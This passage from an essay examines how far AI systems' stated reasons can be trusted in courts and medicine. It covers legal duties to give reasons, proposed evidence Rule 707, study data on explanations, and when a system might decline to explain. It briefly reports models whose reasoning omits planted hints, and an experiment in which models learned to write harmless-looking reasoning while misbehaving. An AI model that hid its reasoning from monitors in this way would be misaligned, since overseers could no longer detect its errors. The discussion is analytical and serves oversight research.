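The two rulings can be reconciled. In Wisconsin the judge was supposed to have other grounds for the sentence, and Loomis could inspect the inputs to his score, whereas in Houston the score could end a career more or less by itself. The Houston court also had a sensible answer to the trade-secret problem. The company would not necessarily have to disclose its method, but a public body should stop using a secret method for any decision that requires one people can check. The same answer fits a system that can't be explained because nobody knows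 how it works.

### Why a court must give reasons

An English case shows why a judgment can't rest on a track record. In *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies* (1999), homeowners sued over a property valuation that had missed signs of subsidence. Each side called an expert. The trial judge preferred the defendant's expert, didn't say why, and dismissed the claim. The Court of Appeal ordered a new trial. The trial judge's decision may have been sound, but without reasons, neither the losing side nor the appeal judges could tell whether there were grounds to appeal.

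If the trial judge had added that 95% of their past decisions had survived appeal, that would not have helped the appeal court. The court looks for errors in this decision by reading the reasons for it.

The figure would also have been circular. A mammogram system has a track record because a biopsy can show independently whether a woman has cancer. Most disputed questions of law have no such independent test, and the closest thing to a right answer is the one whose reasons hold up under argument. In common-law countries, later courts also follow a judgment's reasons as precedent, so a bare result with a confidence level would decide one case but give the next judge nothing to apply.

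Several legal systems require decision-makers to give reasons. The European Court of Human Rights treats reasons as part of a fair trial, and US federal judges must state their reasons when they pass sentence. The duty has large gaps, though. Juries convict people without giving reasons, and the US Supreme Court turns down most appeals the same way. Jury trials have other protections, such as public evidence and directions from the judge on the law, which an AI system's verdict would lack. Still, the gaps show that reasons aren't the only thing that can make a decision legitimate.

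### But do judges' reasons describe their thinking?

Judges may also decide first and find the reasons later. Spamann and Klöhn (2016) came close to running a hint test on judges. They gave 32 US federal judges an appeal from a war crimes tribunal and varied a precedent and some legally irrelevant facts that made the defendant more or less sympathetic. The facts about the defendant affected the decisions, but the precedent had no detectable effect. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy and didn't mention the defendant's character, which researchers would have called unfaithful reasoning in a language model.

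The experiment included too few judges to show how common this is. Even if it is very common, the reply doesn't defeat the case for written reasons. An appeal court checks whether the evidence supports the findings and whether the law leads from them to the result, rather than reading the judgment as a record of the judge's thinking. A judgment is therefore a justification, and it can justify the result even if the judge began with a hunch.

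The law sometimes requires the true reason. When an American prosecutor removes a Black person from a jury and the defence objects, the prosecutor has to give a reason other than race, and the judge must decide whether it is the real one. Judges often check whether the prosecutor kept white jurors to whom the stated reason applied equally well. If the prosecutor says a Black woman was removed because she seemed reluctant to impose the death penalty, but kept a white man who had said much the same, the stated reason looks like a pretext. This is essentially an edited-input test, which courts used long before researchers tried it on language models.

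Apart from any problem of faithfulness, reasons written by a model are weaker than a judge's because writing them doesn't test the decision. Judges sometimes report that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they start drafting, find that the argument doesn't hold together, and change their minds. Writing can therefore correct a decision, even one that started as a hunch. A language model will produce a competent opinion for either side on request, so a judge who settles on a result and then asks a model for the reasons loses this check, and the appeal court can't tell from reading the opinion.

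### Evidence on AI-written legal reasons

Researchers have seldom tested whether a model's legal reasoning is faithful, and the few relevant studies do so indirectly. Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o the war crimes appeal from Spamann and Klöhn's experiment. Its decisions followed the precedent and were unaffected by the sympathetic facts, the reverse of what the judges had done. That is reassuring about one irrelevant influence, but it is an influence that misleads people, and models may be swayed by others. The medical tests suggest the order of the options or an opinion the user has let slip. A clerk who writes "draft an opinion affirming" gives the model a far stronger hint than any remark about a Stanford professor.

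The effect of AI-written reasons on judges is even less studied. Researchers don't seem to have run a trial like the skin or radiology ones, showing judges draft reasons for right and wrong rulings and counting how many wrong rulings they accept. The Dane County trial tested a score rather than an argument, and the trial with law students measured the quality of their work but not whether they resisted bad arguments. Judges' training in resisting persuasive advocates may protect them, but they normally hear an advocate from each side, and a draft from an assistant isn't labelled as advocacy.

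Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* cites a Northwestern University survey in which 60% of the federal judges who answered had used AI for judicial work. That figure includes everything from searching a transcript to drafting, so it doesn't show how many have let a model write the reasons for their decisions.

### What lawyers and judges are told to do

Current guidance mostly makes whoever signs the document responsible for checking it. Under the American Bar Association's formal opinion of July 2024, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. New York's courts have an interim AI policy and a separate AI rule, and the New York State Bar Association's *AI and the Courts* finds that both largely restate existing duties of lawyers and judges. Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026) describes judges setting rules for the lawyers in their courtrooms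 while still working out rules for themselves.

Bloomberg Law's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, blamed errors in an opinion on an intern's use of generative AI and then banned such tools from research and drafting. Interim guidance for the US federal courts, issued in July 2025, is less strict. It advises judges not to delegate core functions such as deciding cases, and to verify whatever an AI tool produces. Guidance for judges in England and Wales discourages them from using chatbots for legal analysis or for research they can't verify. Browning's *The Dawn of the “AI Judge”?* (2025) quotes a 2023 warning by John Roberts, the US Chief Justice, that AI risked "dehumanizing the law".

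Judges following this guidance verify the output rather than seek an account of the model's process. That is right for research but less adequate for drafting. A judge can confirm that the cited cases exist and support the propositions, but these checks don't show whether the judge would have reached the same result without reading a persuasive draft. The skin study's suggestion of deciding first is worth borrowing here, even though the evidence for it in medicine is thin. Before opening the draft, a judge could write down the result and the two or three points that decide it. That takes a few minutes and leaves a record of the judge's own reasons.

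### Proposed Rule 707

AI output can also be offered as evidence, for instance when a party presents a facial recognition match. If an expert witness relies on an AI tool, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 already requires the expert's methods to be reliable. AI output offered without an expert is the harder case. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reprints the abstract of an article in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

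Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the tests for expert evidence to AI output that a party offers without an expert. The federal judiciary published a first version in August 2025 and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Many people thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The Justice Department had cast the only vote against publishing the proposal. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the department, in a 13-page letter, predicted harmful effects on litigation and argued that existing rules were enough.

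*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, by the committee's chair (Furman, 2026), sets out a revised draft. The party offering the output would have to show that it will help the judge or jury, that it rests on sufficient data, and that reliable methods produced it and were reliably applied to the case. This would ordinarily require an expert who could explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

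A note attached to the draft says that when nobody can explain a system's results, the court should usually find that the method hasn't been shown to be reliable. It adds that a party may overcome this by having an expert show how the system was trained and by proving, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate. Courts would also consider whether the validation cases were similar enough to the one at hand, whether people independent of the developer had tested the system, and whether the other side had enough information about how and why the system works.

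This is close to the position that validated performance data can stand in for a process account, with the burden on whoever wants to rely on the output. That rule is reasonable for a facial recognition match, since researchers can test the system on thousands of faces whose owners they know. It would be much harder to meet for ChatGPT's answer about who committed a burglary, because nobody has a validation study for that, and courts should probably exclude the evidence. The note is less convincing on why systems are opaque, where it says that a machine may have "developed the ability to program itself". Most of these systems, including ordinary products, are opaque because training has set billions of numerical weights that no one chose individually. If courts read "in most cases" literally, they would start from a presumption against nearly every modern system, including the well-tested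 ones.

The draft also takes into account that nobody can cross-examine a machine. Bellin would treat an AI system's statements as hearsay, like the words of a person who isn't in court, and use the existing exceptions to decide which to admit. Furman thinks the hearsay rule is a poor fit, because its remedy is cross-examination. *Mata* supports Furman's view, because Schwartz did, in a sense, cross-examine ChatGPT about *Varghese*, and it didn't change its answer. Access to the system would help the opposing party more, because that party could then rerun the question and vary the facts. Under the draft note, courts would consider whether the output can be reproduced and whether the opponent has access to the system.

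None of this is law, and it may never be. In May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend the rule for now and to consult technical experts first. The committee above it agreed in June, as Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* records. No version could take effect for more than three years from May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). When the committee met again on 15 October, it began with a panel on deepfakes, a separate problem that Brinsa (2026) describes in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*. By early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. Ontario is moving faster. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reported that the province expected to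 have the text of its civil rules in November.

Rule 707 wouldn't have helped Eric Loomis even if Wisconsin had adopted it. The federal rules of evidence, apart from those on privilege, don't apply to sentencing or bail decisions, and Wisconsin's rules have similar exceptions. A prosecutor could therefore give a sentencing judge a risk score without proving that it was reliable, although a company would have to prove that to put the same score before a jury in a contract dispute.

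## When should the system decline, and what should it say?

The argument for declining to explain has four premises.

1. A language model's stated reasons often misreport how it reached its answer.
2. Users take those reasons as a true account of how it did so.
3. This leads users to make worse decisions, or to consent because of something false.
4. The system can offer something else that serves users at least as well.

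If all four premises are true, the system should withhold its account of how it reached its answer, tell the user it is doing so, and offer the substitute. But each premise is false in some settings, so the argument doesn't support a general rule.

### Where each premise fails

The tests described earlier show that language models often leave out causes of their answers. Even when a text is accurate, a reader may not be able to tell which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted small open models 50 times from each point in their written solutions to maths problems and counted how often the models reached the same final answer. In one solution, the model twice wrote that it may have made a mistake, and the two remarks look equally important on the page. The first had no effect on the answer. The second uncovered a sign error, and the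 chance of reaching the final answer rose from about 52% to 94%.

Stated reasons are accurate when a risk score comes from readable rules or curves, because these show the calculation the model performs. Software logs of searches and inputs are also accurate about what they cover, as are lists of influences that a developer has confirmed with repeated tests.

There is some evidence that users take stated reasons as a true account of an AI's reasoning. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high school graduates to judge an AI's answers to hard science questions, with 25 people for each type of explanation. Participants also said whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They agreed that it did for 56.5% of the texts the model wrote while solving the problem, and for 83.0% of the explanations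 a different model wrote afterwards, which played no part in producing the answer. These ratings may partly measure clarity, since a tidy explanation is easier to follow.

Readers also do badly when they try to work out the process for themselves. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) showed 80 people a model's reasoning about simple sums and asked which of four earlier sentences, if removed, would change a later one. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In one example, where a model calculates how far a runner sprints in a week, the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step". It didn't depend on the earlier sentence that gives the distance, presumably because the question had already given it. The study tested what changed the wording of later steps, not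 the final answer, so readers might do better at spotting what led to a diagnosis.

This premise is weakest for professionals who check the reasons a system gives. The intensive care clinicians interviewed about deterioration alerts would have examined the patient regardless of the explanation. A lawyer who opens the cited case doesn't need to believe anything about how the tool found it.

The evidence that reasons make decisions worse comes mainly from lay people. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) uses the term "adversarial helpfulness" for explanations that make wrong answers look right, and written reasons had that effect in the skin study. Explanations had a different effect on specialists, slightly improving dermatologists' average accuracy in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. The earlier example of the woman with kidney disease shows the harm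 to consent without the need for a trial.

Sources and accuracy figures work well in place of an explanation when users mainly want to know whether to accept an output, because they bear on that question more directly. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) reports the critics' point that even a perfect copy of a system's reasoning wouldn't show that anyone ought to accept its conclusion. But sources and accuracy figures don't replace an account of how the system reached its decision when software alone has refused someone a loan or an insurance claim, and they can't replace the reasons in a court's judgment.

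### A break-even calculation

The skin study allows a rough comparison of the benefit and harm of written reasons. Relative to the prediction alone, written reasons raised lay people's accuracy by 4.8 percentage points when the classifier was right (13.4 − 8.6) and lowered it by 6.5 points when the classifier was wrong (21.1 − 14.6).

If the classifier is right for a share *a* of cases, written reasons change average accuracy by

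4.8*a* − 6.5(1 − *a*) points.

This is positive when *a* is above 6.5 / 11.3, or about 58%. The study's classifier was right 83.3% of the time. At that accuracy, written reasons would add about 40 correct answers and 11 errors over 1,000 decisions.

Withholding the reasons is better only if the harm from an added error is more than 3.7 times the benefit of an added correct answer. For any accuracy *a*, the threshold is (4.8 / 6.5) × *a* / (1 − *a*), which rises quickly as *a* increases.

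| Share of cases the AI gets right | How many times worse an added error must be |
|---|---|
| 58% | 1.0 |
| 70% | 1.7 |
| 83.3% | 3.7 |
| 90% | 6.6 |
| 95% | 14 |

Whether withholding is better depends on whether the added errors fall on melanomas more often than the added correct answers do. Even if a missed melanoma is far more than 3.7 times as bad as a needless appointment, that alone doesn't justify withholding, because some of the added correct answers are melanomas that people would otherwise have missed, and these count for just as much.

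Suppose a correct answer about a melanoma is worth 20 times as much as one about a harmless mole. If a tenth of the added correct answers concern melanomas, withholding the reasons is better only if more than about half of the added errors concern melanomas too. This is possible, since Zewe reports that the AI tools helped lay people mostly by improving their judgement of harmless moles. To find out, we would need separate figures for the effect of written reasons on judgements of melanomas and harmless moles.

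The calculation's main assumption, which is probably false, is that the 4.8 and 6.5 points stay fixed as the AI's accuracy changes. People may learn to doubt a system that is often wrong and stop checking one that is very good, which would make each of its rare errors more harmful. The 58% figure is therefore an extrapolation from people using a much more accurate system.

The inputs are also uncertain. Xu and colleagues' adjusted estimate of the extra harm has a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 9.3 points. If the benefit stays at 4.8, the threshold at the study's accuracy could range from 2.6 to 80. The earlier cautions about the study also apply, since half the photographs showed melanomas and GPT-4V was explaining another network's predictions.

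Even so, the calculation shows that the case against giving lay people written reasons isn't overwhelming. If the only alternative were a bare prediction, a developer with an accurate system could reasonably choose a fluent paragraph of reasons. But some other options may keep most of the benefit and do less harm.

### Full refusal and checkable sources

A full refusal to explain gives the user only the answer, perhaps with a confidence level. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found a safer option, although a full refusal looks the most cautious. They asked 308 US adults hard yes-or-no questions on general facts and gave them answers from a fictional assistant. The table shows how often people accepted those answers.

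| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and three links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(People accepted wrong answers more often than right ones in the first row because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.)

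Links without an explanation helped people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the links removed most of that protection. But when a bare answer was right, people said they would ask a follow-up question 71.4% of the time, compared with 28.2% when a right answer came with an explanation. A patient who is flatly refused an explanation can easily get one from another chatbot.

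The links worked even though 189 of the 308 people never clicked on one. They were also unusually good, leading to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages that could contradict a wrong answer. Many systems in use write their answers from the documents they cite, so the answer and the source may be wrong in the same way.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) show how this can go wrong with doctors in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They gave 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 written questions each. The physicians answered each question, saw an AI's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether the passages supported it, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

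When the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, physicians who saw no support for the AI in the citations kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a citation supported the AI kept it in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the citations themselves may not have caused the difference, because a physician who already found the AI's answer convincing might have read the passages more generously. No group saw the same answers without citations. Still, a source that a doctor can check isn't much protection if it is accurate but doesn't settle the question about this patient.

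### Arguments against the answer

A system can also give the case against its own answer. Palod and colleagues compared this with four other formats on questions the AI had answered correctly half the time.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that text | 66.0% | 51.0% |
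| Reasons for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Reasons for and against, written afterwards | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the researchers' figures, giving both sides helped people accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones. Summaries did too, to a smaller degree, although the researchers conclude that only giving both sides did. One-sided reasons written afterwards were the only format that made people accept more wrong answers than the bare answer did. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even the gap between 54.2% and 46.9% could easily be chance. Giving both sides is promising but needs a bigger trial, preferably with patients or clinicians.

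### Labels, delays and tested changes

Labelling a rationale as written after the fact is honest, but there is little evidence that it makes anyone more careful. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a school student's survey of 52 people, found high trust in short advisory texts wherever the disclaimer appeared. One person felt more confident because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. But people who saw no disclaimer still rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, against 3.40 for those who saw one in bold, so the scale can't have measured much. A specific label, such as "a second program wrote this explanation after the result", may work better than a general warning under every answer.

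*Showing reasons after the user has committed to a view* creates a record of what the user thought independently, but the user can still be misled. Chanda's physicians all answered before they saw the AI's view, and 15 times one of them still gave up a right answer for a wrong one that seemed to have a citation behind it. This approach also has a drawback when the system is better than its user. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that in the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors working with the AI didn't clearly beat the AI working alone, so a doctor who sticks to a first impression may be rejecting good advice.

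Xu and colleagues suggest giving clinicians a short rationale in routine cases, and more evidence, including conflicting findings, when the clinician's diagnosis differs from the AI's. They would also consider a second human opinion when the AI's suggestion has greatly changed an assessment. This approach seems better than a fixed delay for everyone because it focuses the clinician's time on cases where the clinician or the AI must be wrong.

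*Reporting tested changes to the input* gives users a true but partial account of how the system reached its answer, such as "without the heart defect, the system's answer would have been different". The developer has to run the edited case rather than ask the model what would happen. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked language models to edit an input so that their own prediction would change. The edits usually worked but were far larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest possible edit, the models typically changed too little and the prediction stayed the same. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) sensibly counts an edit as faithful only if the same model changes its prediction when it reads the edited text.

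Testing takes a lot of computation, as *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) warns for long prompts. If a case has ten findings, and the developer runs the original and one edited version per finding ten times each, that takes 110 runs. Testing every pair of findings would add 450. A hospital could do this for a contested decision, but probably not for every question on a ward.

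By default, the system should therefore give its answer with checkable sources, the strongest argument against it and a relevant accuracy figure. When somebody wants to contest a result, it is also worth testing which changes to the input would change the result. Any rationale should be labeled as one, and the system should refuse entirely only when it has nothing checkable to offer.

### Four cases

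The following replies answer the question "Why did it give this result?" Their figures are invented, and a real system would need its own.

**A patient with a skin photo.** All four premises are at their strongest here. The patient can't judge the reasons, may not see a doctor afterwards, and needs to know what to do more than how a network sorted the pixels. Xu and colleagues suggest that similar images might suit lay people because they invite comparison. But in their own experiment, such images led to larger losses than the bare prediction when the AI was wrong. Xu's other suggestion, in Columbia DBMI's article, is more useful. An AI should help patients arrive at the clinic with what they noticed, what remains uncertain and what they want to ask. For a mole that the app rates as probably harmless, it could reply:

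> This app can't reliably explain how it reached this result. In tests, 3 in 100 moles with this result were melanoma. If yours is new, changing, bleeding or unlike your others, show it to a doctor. Bring this photo and a note of when you first noticed the change.

**A radiologist.** A specialist can check reasons against the scan, so the case for withholding a justification is weak. The case for withholding an untested process account is still good, since a false one could hide a shortcut such as a scanner mark. For a lung nodule with an 87% cancer probability, the system could reply:

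> Of the last 100 nodules at this hospital with scores between 80% and 90%, 84 proved to be cancer. There is no tested explanation of how the system scored this nodule, but the findings for and against cancer will appear after you record your own reading.

If the developer has validated a heat map on this kind of scan, the radiologist should also get the heat map, with a note on the test results.

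**A lawyer's memo.** The substitute does almost all the work here, provided the lawyer reads the passages. Chanda's result suggests that the danger lies less in invented cases than in real ones that seem to support a wrong conclusion. The tool should therefore search for authority on the other side and put it in the memo. It could reply:

> Each point in the memo links to the passage that supports it. The search log lists the courts, dates and terms covered, and includes a separate search for cases that go against your client's position. The tool can't reliably report why it selected this argument, so the passages are a better basis for judging it.

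**A bail score.** The system shouldn't decline here, because the defendant may lose their liberty and needs to find any mistake. A short public formula makes a complete process account possible:

> The score is 4 out of 6, with two points for missing court dates in the past two years, one for a pending charge and one for an earlier conviction. Of every 100 people released in this county with that score, 27 missed a court date or were arrested again and 73 did not.

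The defendant's lawyer can check those facts in a few minutes. If the score comes from a model that nobody can explain, the system should decline to give a score, and the judge should decide without one. Refusing to explain the score and giving an accuracy figure instead isn't good enough.

### Would declining protect developers?

One objection is that a developer could easily put "no reliable account is available" on every product and never be held responsible for a bad explanation.

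This is a real danger, so a developer should be allowed to use the phrase only after testing its system. If tests have shown that a chest X-ray classifier relies on the portable scanner's mark, the developer has a partial process account, and it would be false to tell a radiologist that there is none. A developer that has run no tests should say so instead. In either case, it should publish what it tested and what it found, so that hospitals can compare products.

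Giving a fluent but false reason doesn't make developers any more accountable than declining to explain, because it misleads investigators while looking like cooperation. A hospital can at least learn where the risk lies from an admission that nobody knows why a system reached an answer.

### Would it block appeals?

The system must not decline when a person needs the explanation to contest a decision. Houston's teachers couldn't challenge a score they couldn't recalculate, and CK couldn't contest a credit assessment without knowing how the agency had used her data.

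An appeal in medicine usually works differently, because another clinician can decide the case again, as in California's independent medical reviews.

Some people will need to investigate the system later, for example after an injury. A hospital that declines to explain to a patient how the system reached its output should keep the exact input, the output, the model version and any documents the model retrieved. An expert could then rerun the case with one fact changed to see whether the output changes. Without those records, declining to explain would block an appeal, as would giving an explanation that nobody could test.

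### Users and auditors

The strongest objection to hiding the reasoning text is that some errors appear only there. If a model writes that it is following a wrong diagnosis from the referral letter, a reader who can't see that text could miss the mistake. In Young's tests, the reasoning texts mentioned the planted hint far more often than the final answers did.

This is a good reason to keep the text and let auditors read it, but not necessarily to show it to every user. Auditors here means a hospital's safety staff, regulators, outside researchers and court-appointed experts. Barez and colleagues reject chain of thought as an explanation on its own, but still want people to use it for monitoring. Incomplete text can help a monitor as long as it contains some sign of the problem.

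Patients and auditors need different things from the same text. An auditor who reads 10,000 cases and finds 200 that mention a colleague's opinion has learned something important, even if a colleague's opinion also influenced another 300 that don't mention it. But a patient reads only one case, and if the text doesn't mention the referral letter, the patient will naturally conclude that it had no influence.

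Auditors also often know that the answer was wrong, which may help. When Du and colleagues trained a model to pick out the steps that mattered, it did fairly well on solutions with wrong answers and poorly on those with right ones. Their models were small and the problems were mathematical, so the result may not hold for a missed cancer. Still, it suggests that reasoning text may be more useful for investigating a known error than for reassuring someone about an answer that seems fine.

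For this to work, developers mustn't train the model to write reasoning that pleases its readers. Otherwise, it could learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while still misbehaving, as models did in an experiment by Baker and colleagues. Keeping the text from ordinary users gives developers one less reason to polish it.

The distinction between users and auditors can't be permanent, though. A patient who sues gains the right to have an expert examine the evidence, and a defendant needs that right from the start. Auditors also have to be independent of the developer, because if only the company can read the text, the objection about shielding developers still fully applies.

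### What developers show now

General-purpose assistants already separate the two audiences to some extent. Palod and colleagues report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries of a model's reasoning rather than the reasoning itself.

When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it explained why it hid the model's raw reasoning from users. It wanted to monitor that text for signs of misbehaviour, so it couldn't train the model to make the text acceptable to users, and it didn't want to show them the text without that training. It also cited competitive advantage. The need for monitoring fits the distinction between users and auditors, but competitive advantage is equally a reason to keep the text from outside auditors.

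In February 2025, Anthropic showed users the raw reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a warning that the text might not reflect what was happening inside the model. When it released its next models in May, it began to summarise longer reasoning texts.

A summary is one step further from the process than the written reasoning, because a second model writes it and leaves parts out. If three pages of reasoning mention a colleague's diagnosis once, the summary may well drop it, leaving users with a fluent argument that lacks the most useful sentence in the original.

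Specialist tools have emphasized sources more. LexisNexis advertised the linked citations in Lexis+ AI as free of hallucinations, meaning they led to real documents. That promise didn't cover the errors the Stanford team counted, such as real sources that didn't support the answer. OpenEvidence, a question-answering service for doctors, also attaches references to the medical literature. Developers of such tools could learn a lot by repeating Chanda's experiment with their own products and adding a group that sees the same answers without references.
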